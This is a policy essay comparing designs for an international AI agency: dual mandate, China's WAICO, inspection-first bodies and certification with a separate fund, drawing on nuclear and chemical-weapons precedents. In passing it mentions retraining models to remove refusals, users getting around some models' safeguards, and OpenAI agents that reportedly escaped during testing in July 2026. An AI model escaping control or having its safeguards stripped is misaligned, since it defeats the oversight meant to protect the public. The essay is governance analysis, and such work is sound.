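Selection is a problem for all these studies. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so weapons programmes may follow assistance even where the assistance did nothing to cause them.

Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 have dangerous neighbours. Fifteen of those 20 ask for nuclear help and get it, and so do 20 of the 80 safer countries. Suppose that one in five of the threatened countries later starts a weapons programme, whether or not it received help, and that none of the safer countries does. Three of the 35 countries with help start a programme (8.6%), compared with one of the 65 without it (1.5%). Help appears to make a weapons programme more than five times as likely, although in this example it has no effect.

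Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing threatened countries only with other threatened countries, which removes the difference in the example. In real data they can count past wars and hostile neighbours, but they cannot observe what a leader privately fears or plans. Fuhrmann's finding that help is most dangerous in threatened countries doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect it both if help tempts frightened leaders and if frightened leaders seek help.

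Suppliers can bias the results in the other direction. If they refuse reactors to the countries they trust least, the remaining recipients will look unusually peaceful. Miller found only one country, Libya, where outsiders clearly prevented a power reactor, and it already had a weapons programme. He therefore doubts that supplier refusals explain his results, though he cannot rule it out.

Sweden is a case of selection that turned out well. Its government set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on heavy water from the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Cheap American fuel also encouraged Sweden to choose a type of reactor less suited to making weapons.

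The same dependence gave the United States leverage over Taiwan. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Threats to withdraw military protection and aid also mattered. Miller thinks this dependence may make large energy programmes safer than smaller kinds of help. Losing a power programme could cripple an economy, while losing a few IAEA projects does a government very little harm.

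Hymans adds that aid can weaken a weapons programme by giving scientists somewhere else to go. Yugoslavia received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe when there were few controls on how it was used. Yugoslav scientists made contacts abroad, and many became more willing to argue with the government or to leave, which sped up the collapse of the nuclear programme. Hymans accepts that aid helped some other countries towards a bomb, so Yugoslavia is a reason to doubt any simple rule about training, including the rule that it is always safe.

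### Which kinds of AI help can be undone

None of these percentages can be applied to AI. The nuclear studies are about governments building one kind of weapon, which requires scarce materials. Dangerous uses of AI might not need a government. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that criminals or other malicious users could use advanced systems to design dangerous chemicals or write malicious software. This could happen in a recipient country even if its government kept every promise.

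The nuclear record suggests two questions about each form of help. Can the agency see how people use it, and what do they keep if the agency withdraws it? The table starts with the help that is easiest to supervise and reverse.

| Form of help | What the agency can see | What it can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application on the agency's servers, such as a tool for reading X-rays | Almost all use | All further use | Past results |
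| Monitored access to a general model | Requests and answers | All further use | The answers, which could help to train an imitation |
| Computing time | How much people use, but often not what for | All further use | Any model or software they have made |
| Trained staff | Who took the course | Further courses | The skills |
| Model weights | Nothing, once people run them privately | Nothing | The whole model, in any number of copies |

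A finished application is the safest to share because it does one job. An X-ray tool is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, and the agency can notice if a clinic sends it thousands of images that are not X-rays. But if the agency gives the clinic a copy to run on its own computer, the application belongs at the bottom of the table with other model weights. Even then, a narrow tool is less dangerous than a general one.

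General models have many uses, some of them harmful, so the agency would have to check requests before answering them. Cutting off a user afterwards would not erase a dangerous answer the user had already saved. Filtering would also block some legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions. The agency could give trusted laboratories wider access after checking who they were, but somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualified.

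Limiting each country's computing time protects well against the training of new frontier models but poorly against the misuse of existing ones. Under the 10,000-chip programme, each country's 100 chips would take about 79 years to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at the speed assumed earlier for a hypothetical data centre. But 100 chips are plenty to modify an existing model, for instance by retraining it to answer requests that its developer had taught it to refuse.

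Training cannot be reversed either, and Fuhrmann's results suggest that it may not be harmless. Still, engineers can work in only one place at once. Some will emigrate, as Yugoslavia's scientists did, which would reduce the risk at home but also waste much of the agency's development spending. The content of the course matters more than the number of graduates. Teaching hospital staff to check a model's diagnoses carries little risk, but teaching people to remove a model's safeguards is very risky, even when the purpose is to test the safeguards.

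### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Because nuclear fuel is a physical object, a supplier can count the fuel rods it delivers and the used ones that come back, and a state that returns a rod no longer has it. Russia has long taken back the used fuel from reactors it supplies, which leaves the customer with nothing to reprocess. Power reactors also need regular deliveries of new fuel, which the supplier can stop.

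Model weights are a computer file, so a state can return or delete one copy and secretly keep another. No inspector could prove that no other copy existed. The model also does not run out, and its owner can keep using it without anything more from the developer. New hardware or better models may make it less attractive, but they do not reduce its dangerous capabilities.

Nuclear help was also hard to take back, so the difference between it and AI should not be exaggerated. After Canada ended its nuclear help to India, India kept running CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied. But a fuel supplier can limit the damage by stopping deliveries, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies and distribute them worldwide.

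This makes the number of recipients very important. Suppose each organisation holding the weights independently has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year. With fifty, it is 64%. If the agency gave every member a copy in order to be fair, it would almost certainly lose control of the weights within a few years. Keeping the model in one or two secure places and letting members use it remotely would give them most of the same services, but they would depend on whoever ran the servers.

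### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Before Law and Ho wrote about the dual mandate, Lewis Ho and co-authors from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI described what an international body for sharing frontier AI might look like. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies, similar to Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. The Collaborative could buy access to existing models, pay companies to develop suitable ones, or build its own.

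They give three reasons why companies might not do this unaided. Commercial models may work badly in some languages or reflect the wrong values, their prices may be too high, and companies may restrict access to protect their secrets, which can prevent useful local adaptations. The Collaborative could deal with the first two problems without giving anyone the weights. Adaptation is harder, but local developers could send their training data to the Collaborative's servers and use the adapted model there.

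The first obstacle is that access alone may not help much, because people also need electricity, internet connections, training and local businesses that can turn a model into something useful. Ho and colleagues expect these to cost a great deal, and doubt whether the Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid. This is partly reassuring about safety, since the money would go mainly to schools and networks, which are among the least dangerous things an agency could provide.

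The danger of spreading harmful technology is a more serious obstacle, particularly to the Collaborative's more ambitious purpose. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral group of countries with its own powerful AI might calm a race between states, since falling behind would matter less. The group could also use its models to repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure, or to study threats before they became common. But attackers could use the same models to find weaknesses to exploit, so a leak could do more damage as the models became more useful for protection.

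One proposal is for members to agree on a clear mandate and strict limits on moving the model weights. The Collaborative might also exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept common rules. Exclusion would be awkward to apply because the countries with the most money and expertise also have large armed forces that want AI. A strict test would keep out some of the most valuable members, and a lenient one would look like favouritism. Requiring every member to accept the same rules is fairer, but a state could still sign, copy the model and leave.

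A workable Collaborative would therefore run its most capable models itself and sell or give members access to them. This would satisfy a country that wanted better clinics but disappoint one that wanted to stop depending on foreigners, and that independence is a large part of a neutral coalition's appeal. Members would also have to trust the Collaborative's staff not to read their requests for other purposes or cut off their access in a political dispute.

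### The case against withholding help

Refusing to help can also be dangerous. Miller argues that a government that stops another country from starting a nuclear energy programme may lose a way to monitor that country and put pressure on it. Power programmes involve foreign suppliers, visible sites and usually safeguards, all of which intelligence agencies can watch.

He tested this with 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The analysts underestimated the country's progress in 52% of assessments when it had no energy programme, but in only 15% when it had one. However, they overestimated countries with energy programmes much more often, so they were right about a third of the time in both groups. The sample also includes only documents that the US government chose to release.

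Inspectors and American analysts both missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In 1983 the CIA still thought Iraq could not build a bomb unless somebody sold it a large reactor, but Iraq had turned to enriching uranium instead.

Strict conditions can also send customers to another supplier. American negotiators have sometimes asked partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a condition known as the "gold standard". Miller opposes making this a general demand because buyers can go to Russia, which does not ask for it. In AI, customers may instead download free open-weight models, which is why Gomes wants governments to offer supervised access.

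This is a strong argument for sharing abilities that free models already have, since refusing to share them prevents almost nothing. It is much weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because refusal still delays their spread, although perhaps not by much. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many more groups could afford. The delay is more useful if people spend it repairing vulnerable software or preparing medical defences.

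Monitored access would not reveal everything either. A state could run its hospitals on the agency's service and its weapons research on a private copy of a free model, just as states with nuclear power stations have designed bombs secretly at other sites. Supervision also gives an agency influence only if suppliers act together. When Miller wrote, eleven of the twelve countries that made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear exports. Even so, the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities, and both countries kept their weapons programmes. AI suppliers have no comparable group, and American and Chinese suppliers compete for the same customers.

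The agency's best course would be to offer older and narrower systems freely and keep the most capable general models on servers it could monitor. Before releasing any model's weights, it should compare the model with those people can already download. Releasing a model that is better at Swahili is easy to defend, but the agency should keep the weights of one that is better at chemistry, because that skill could help people make weapons.

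### Spreading AI and speeding it up

Promotion could also make the frontier advance faster. Spreading AI gives more people abilities that already exist, such as when a clinic starts using a two-year-old model to read X-rays, whereas advancing the frontier faster would bring new abilities sooner and leave less time to test them or write rules. This would affect every country, including those that had never asked the agency for anything.

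Ho and colleagues treat distributing AI and developing new frontier models as separate functions. In their scheme, distribution clearly helps to spread AI's benefits, while development only might. An agency could distribute AI without developing frontier models, but some of its work would not fall clearly under either function.

The agency's spending is the least worrying way it could add to the danger. The cost of renting 10,000 chips for a year, estimated earlier at €263 million, is less than 0.3% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2025. Even 100,000 chips would come to less than 3%. Some of what the agency paid for chips and model access would help companies build their next models, but private customers already provide far more money. The companies' progress would not noticeably slow if a modest agency stopped buying.

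Research that helps poorer users is harder to separate from research that helps frontier companies. If the agency funded a method that halved the computing needed to run a model, so that rural clinics could afford it, frontier companies could use the same method and spend their savings on training a larger model. The agency could reduce this risk by favouring work that is useful mainly to its intended users, such as medical trials and recordings of neglected languages. It might also have outside experts review efficiency research before publishing it, though slowing that research would make AI more expensive for the poorest users.

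Building a frontier model of its own would push the agency furthest into the race. Ho and colleagues hope that a neutral coalition would calm the competition, but existing leaders might see it as another rival and work faster. The agency's inspectors would have to judge a model made by their own colleagues. The model would also cost far more than the agency's other work. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic plan that came to $5 billion over four years, which is about ten times as much per year as the entire modest agency costed earlier.

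Belfield's mandate could allow the agency to develop more capable models itself. An agency told to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of frontier AI models" could reasonably claim that a more capable model would contribute more. Founders who wanted only to spread AI could prohibit the agency from training, or paying others to train, any model above the threshold at which its own inspectors would intervene. Poorer members would lose little, because a larger model would not provide the electricity, teachers and local businesses that many of them need first.

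## Dual, promotion-first, inspection-first or separate bodies

Founders who worry about these harms could begin with only promotion or only inspection, or give the two jobs to different organisations. China has already launched a promotion-first body for AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate is a working example of an inspection-first body, and scholars have published plans for an AI equivalent and for separate bodies.

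### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August, 37 countries had signed. Most are in Asia and Africa, and they include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa.

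The agreement's stated aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", which would suit a dual mandate, but the work itself is nearly all promotion. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities: building up members' AI skills and access, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, but neither list includes inspection.

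Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), observes that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them. She also sees an opportunity for WAICO to spread better testing, since studies have found that users can get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. Members would probably welcome tests of models they were about to use, but it is less clear whether WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, would publish a damaging result about a Chinese company.

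The benefits announced so far are modest. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year. Blablová notes that little is known about how WAICO will pay for its work.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping presenting WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. Richer countries have mostly stayed away. In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) notes that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and India are absent. He attributes the EU's absence to its different approach to regulation, and India's partly to Pakistan's membership. None of the nine governments that signed the Paris declaration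 had joined by August.

### Two inspection-first models

The OPCW exists to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons outright. Its inspectors watch members destroy their stocks and check that chemical plants are not making new weapons. In July 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, bringing the total destroyed to about 72,000 tonnes.

The OPCW also has a small assistance role, though it has no duty to make the chemical industry grow. The Convention protects members' right to use chemistry for peaceful purposes, and the OPCW trains chemists, supports laboratories and helps members prepare for a chemical attack. Much of this help makes inspection easier, since a chemist who can identify nerve agents is useful to both the member and the inspectorate.

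The OPCW has slightly more members than the IAEA, even though it offers little promotion. One reason is that the ban on chemical weapons applies equally to all members. Another is that, since 2000, members have been unable to trade certain chemicals with countries outside the Convention. American chemical companies supported ratification partly to avoid losing that business. Market access can evidently help bring in a major power, whereas promotion is unlikely to do so for frontier AI.

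The comparison makes inspection-first designs look more promising than they are, though, because states accept inspectors much more easily when they no longer want what the inspectors are checking for. By the 1990s the United States and Russia were already prepared to give up their chemical weapons, whereas both leading AI powers want better AI for their economies and armed forces.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* keeps the mandate narrow because states with very different values may still agree on avoiding a catastrophe, which is also why the OPCW's narrow mandate works. The organisation would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, though branches for ethics, human rights or data governance could be added later. Bayer wants the EU to lead because she thinks that other countries trust the United States less than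 they did and that China's approach meets ideological resistance.

Her organisation would enforce its rules by controlling access to models instead of sending inspectors to data centres. Outside software usually reaches a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), a channel to the owner's servers. Companies would need a licence for the APIs of high-risk models. If they broke the rules, the organisation could remove them from its register or revoke their access keys. An emergency unit could meet within hours. States could veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement, so Russia could not protect an offender as it protected Syria.

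In Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer proposes an organisation that includes companies alongside states, researchers and civil society. She argues that companies can speed up agreements that hesitant governments delay, because they want access to world markets. She accepts that including them also creates a risk of regulatory capture. She would let companies help to regulate APIs, but not define the categories of risk on their own.

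Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs or keep a system private. Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because people who run a downloaded copy need no API. Her plan relies on powerful models increasingly staying on their owners' servers, but Alicia García Herrero, another CEIAS expert, thinks China is trying to make open-weight models the world's default. API licences would also have done nothing about the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026, because those agents were still in testing.

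### Certification with a separate fund

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators met minimum standards, while national regulators oversaw the companies. Foreign inspectors would therefore have less chance to learn a company's secrets. States with little expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

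Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Each country would have to write these penalties into its own law to be certified. Governments normally struggle to agree on sanctions because each prefers to let others bear the cost. Under this plan, the penalties would apply automatically unless governments acted together to prevent them.

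Trager and colleagues want "the IAIO or a separate organization" to share safe AI and its benefits. The separate organisation could be a development fund, such as the one Guterres proposed or an enlarged Current AI. Neither comes with safety conditions, but a separate fund can reward compliance, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does.

That treaty phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has helped developing countries pay for the change. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. For many projects the fund pays in instalments, and it releases the next one after the country's promised cuts are verified. An AI fund could similarly require a valid IAIO certificate before granting each year's computing time.

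### The four designs compared

Belfield's IAIA is the dual-mandate entry in the table. The costs come from the earlier estimate for a modest agency. The figure for separate bodies is probably too high, because it assumes that the fund would duplicate all €25 million of the agency's offices and support staff.

| Test | Dual mandate (IAIA) | Promotion first (WAICO) | Inspection first (Bayer's organisation, OPCW) | Separate bodies (IAIO and a fund) |
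|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Countries that want chips or training; frontier states only if their rivals comply | 37 countries by August 2026, without the US, the EU or Japan | 193 for chemical weapons; for AI, governments that fear a catastrophe | Countries that need certified markets; almost any developing country for the fund |
| Speed of founding | Slow; the IAEA took 43 months | Under 12 months from proposal to signing | Over 14 years for the OPCW; faster for API licences | About a year for the fund; longer for certification |
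| Yearly cost | €127 million, or €390 million with 10,000 chips | Not public; €50 million on the earlier estimate, without chips | €77 million | Up to €152 million, or €415 million with 10,000 chips |
| Independence of safety findings | Weak unless the charter protects it | No inspectors to protect | Strong, though companies could still capture it | Strong, but dependent on national regulators |
| Risk of spreading capability | Moderate, if inspectors can check what the agency gives | High, because membership is open and support for open models is a stated function | Low, apart from leaks by inspectors | Moderate if the fund requires a certificate, high if it does not |
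| If a major power stays out | Promotion continues, but safeguards lose much of their value | Work continues with the remaining suppliers | Inspectors lose their main targets; licences may still reach companies that sell abroad | The fund continues, but trade penalties against a large economy hurt those who impose them |

Cost should not decide the choice. Even the generous allowance for a second organisation adds only 6% to an agency that supplies 10,000 chips.

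WAICO clearly has the advantage in speed. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, no country had announced before the signing ceremony that it would join, and then 29 did so at once. But they were agreeing to receive training and exchange ideas, which requires almost nothing of a government. China, the only leading AI power among them, did not have to open any data centres to inspectors. WAICO's success is good evidence that countries want an AI organisation that helps them, but very little evidence of whether they would accept inspections.

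A major power's absence matters more. Without the United States, the IAIA could still run courses and rent chips, and its members would still want it to. The agency would gradually become a promotion body with a small inspectorate that mostly visited countries without frontier AI.

The IAIO's trade penalties would be hard to use against the United States, because so many products now involve American AI that a strict import ban would disrupt the economies that imposed it. Such a ban is a believable threat against a small country that wants to become a haven for careless developers. Bayer's licences would probably have more effect on American companies, because each could lose its European customers without Europe losing every American product. But the licences would cover only the models those companies sold abroad.

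The record of the nuclear and aviation regulators suggests that separating promotion from safeguarding makes an agency more independent, but only to a limited extent. The IAIO has a particular weakness here because it would judge a national regulator by whether it had suitable laws and enough qualified staff. America's Federal Aviation Administration would probably have passed such a test while its managers were overruling their own engineers about Boeing. The IAIO would therefore need to back its certificates with some direct testing of models, perhaps on a random sample from each country.

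Belfield's best argument for a dual mandate is that an agency can withdraw its help from a country that breaks the rules. But under the Secure Chips Agreement, exporting governments would control his most valuable incentive. They would need only a report from the agency on whether a buyer qualified, and an inspectorate with no promotion staff could write that just as well. The agency would need a promotion department only for smaller benefits, such as training and rented computing time, and a separate fund could supply those on the same condition.

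If the bodies are separate, poorer countries that ratify an inspection treaty first have to trust that the fund will follow. Founders could reduce this problem by creating both bodies in one treaty that takes effect as a whole. A separate fund might also ignore the certifier, because the fund's managers would want to show results. A dual-mandate agency would face similar pressure from its own promotion staff, but its governing board could at least settle the dispute in one meeting.

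Competition would weaken any of these conditions. In the earlier invented example, a state without frontier AI gained 4 points by continuing to comply. If WAICO offered 4 of that state's 6 points of withdrawable benefits without inspection, the state's gain from complying would fall to zero. The certifying body would then have to offer something WAICO did not, such as better models, or negotiate common conditions with China.

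### Remedies for a dual mandate

Governments may still prefer a single agency, particularly if developing countries will not sign anything else. They could write protections for safety work into the agency's charter.

The first is a separate budget and chain of command for inspection. Members would vote on the inspection budget separately and prohibit transfers to other departments. The board would appoint the chief inspector for a single long term, and the inspector would report directly to the board without needing the director general's approval. This deals with the drift of money, staff and ambition towards promotion. In the earlier staffing example, a protected budget would have prevented the director from moving 30 people out of inspection. It would not stop inspectors from choosing quick tests that looked productive, or make members pay on time.

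When the US Atomic Energy Commission separated its promotional and regulatory work, the same commissioners remained responsible for both, as an AI agency's board would be. The agency could reduce this conflict by having a smaller safety committee choose the chief inspector. Countries that host a frontier company or receive large amounts of computing time from the agency would have no seats on the committee.

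A safety veto over assistance would guard against the spread of harmful capabilities. The agency could not release model weights, open access to a general model or supply a large amount of computing time without the chief inspector's written approval. The board could overrule a refusal only by a large majority and with published reasons. The veto should cover only these three kinds of help, since lower-risk help, such as a course on checking medical diagnoses, does not need weeks of review.

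Once hospitals relied on a model, an inspector who found a fault could hardly switch the model off overnight. The chief inspector should therefore refuse to approve an essential service unless the agency has arranged a replacement from a different developer. That would make promotion more expensive, but it would remove much of the pressure to tolerate a dangerous fault.

Publishing findings makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result. The agency could give a company 30 days to reply and then publish, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Bayer wants her organisation to publish its audit results and enforcement actions. Publication would also help with the problem of measurement, because members could credit the agency for faults its inspectors found as well as for new computing centres. It may also help the agency's reputation, since outsiders could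 check whether the evidence supported reassurances from a director who also had a technology to promote.

Publication will not reveal tests that were too weak to find anything, so members also need an outside audit. Suppose the agency clears 20 models a year, one of them wrongly, and independent testers re-examine five chosen at random. Even if the testers never miss a fault, they have only a 25% chance of catching the bad model. If the agency makes one such mistake every year, the chance of catching at least one rises to 68% over four years. A random sample would therefore be better at exposing a captured or careless inspectorate than at stopping a particular dangerous model. The auditors could come from national AI safety institutes, provided none of them checked a company from its own country. Bayer adds appeals, rotating seats and public comment periods, which would help smaller companies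 challenge rules that favoured the largest ones.

Finally, the charter could rank safety first. This would address cases in which a safety check would delay or stop a project, and it would give a chief inspector a legal reason to resist the director. The clause must be specific to be of much use. If it required proof that a model was safe, the agency would have to reject everything. It could instead borrow the IAEA's rule on missing evidence and require the agency to treat the standards as unmet when a company or state withholds what they require. The Federal Aviation Administration's experience after 1996 suggests that changing a regulator's priorities does little by itself if the regulator still depends on the company for expertise.

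With all five protections, the inspectorate would have its own money, chief and auditors, so it would be close to a separate body that shared a board and a building with the promotion staff. The main remaining advantage of the single agency would be political, because countries could not join for the help without also accepting the inspectors. If founders are unwilling to adopt the separate budget and the veto, they would do better to create two organisations.

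### Which half comes first

Governments might start with either promotion or inspection, whichever is easier, and add the other later. A legal scholar's proposal on Völkerrechtsblog is promotion-first and would give WAICO authority over safety standards and monitoring. WAICO already has members, a headquarters and China's support, so this would save several years of diplomacy.

But it would require countries that joined for help to accept an obligation they had avoided, and they would have little reason to, since they would already have the training. The first members and staff would also shape the organisation's norms. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that WAICO's agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With three members, two could be enough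 to adopt the first rules of procedure. If all 37 ratified, a decision could need 17 votes, which would make an early rule harder to change.

Some of the lock-in would happen outside the Council. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to CEIAS's collection, argues that institutions gradually define best practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If a country's engineers had trained on Chinese systems and its ministries ran on them, adopting an international inspector's different standard would be expensive and inconvenient.

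An agency that started with inspection would develop different habits, and they would be hard to change. Its founders would probably be rich countries with AI companies, or at least with testing institutes, and they would write rules that protected trade secrets. Staff would be cautious about sharing anything. An inspectorate could add a small assistance programme fairly easily, as the OPCW's training work suggests, but a large computing fund would cost several times as much as the inspections. Once inspections had reassured the frontier states about one another, those states would have less reason to pay for the fund.

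Whichever side gets what it wants first can therefore lose interest in the other half. The founding treaty could address this by linking help and inspections in instalments. For example, if donors had promised 10,000 chips, they could supply 2,000 for every 20 of the world's hundred largest data centres that opened to inspection. Recipients would then have a reason to press for inspections in other countries, and frontier states could not get the full inspection system without paying for the help. If the United States refused to take part, both the help and the inspections would stop early, which would at least keep the agency from becoming a promotion body by accident.

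If founders cannot agree on such a schedule, inspection should come first. If the inspectorate never gains a fund, poorer countries will be disappointed, but they can seek help from WAICO, Current AI or ordinary aid. They have no comparable source of independent safety findings. Waiting for the perfect order is also risky. Wallsten (2026), in *AI Governance*, warns that the longer governments wait, the more AI governance will rest on untested foundations, and the harder they will be to replace.

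### Could the same agency slow AI down?

Some people now want an international body to slow or stop frontier development until researchers know how to make more capable systems safe, as well as check that companies follow safety standards. After the UN meetings of September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building". Pacing means controlling how fast the technology advances, and capacity-building is a common diplomatic term for promotion.

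*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a more drastic plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while preserving current beneficial uses. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Legal bans and several kinds of verification would stop research towards it. The plan's proposers think it would have been technically workable with the AI of 2025, but admit that governments lacked the will to adopt it.

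An agency could slow the creation of more powerful models while spreading the use of existing ones, and the two goals might support each other. A halt would freeze the present gap between countries, and countries that are behind would want something in return. Access to existing models would be an obvious form of compensation, and those models would stay valuable for longer because nothing better would replace them.

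Belfield's mandate does not fit this arrangement, because it would oblige the agency to accelerate the contribution of whatever models were most capable at the time. If the agency ordered a halt, a company could cite that duty against it, much as Iran cites the IAEA's. The IAEA avoids the most direct form of this conflict because it can encourage power stations while helping to prevent bombs, but a single frontier model may be both the product and the hazard.

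Founders who wanted the agency to be able to slow development could change the promotion duty to "widen access to AI systems that have met the agency's safety standards". The agency would then have no duty to speed up the arrival of new systems. The founders would also need to decide who could end a halt in development. Promotion staff should have no vote on that decision, because their partners would be waiting for better models.

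Promotion and inspection would still conflict in practice. Under the 2025 plan, the ban would also cover research that made the agreement harder to verify. A method for training models with much less computing power could do that, because inspectors find large training runs by looking for large numbers of chips. The same method might be very useful to a university in a poor country, so a promotion department would want to fund it.

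The agency's own chips would also need monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, a pool of 10,000 chips would take about 289 days to complete a training run at the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. During a halt, inspectors would have to check that their colleagues at the agency were not renting out enough computing power in one place to break it.
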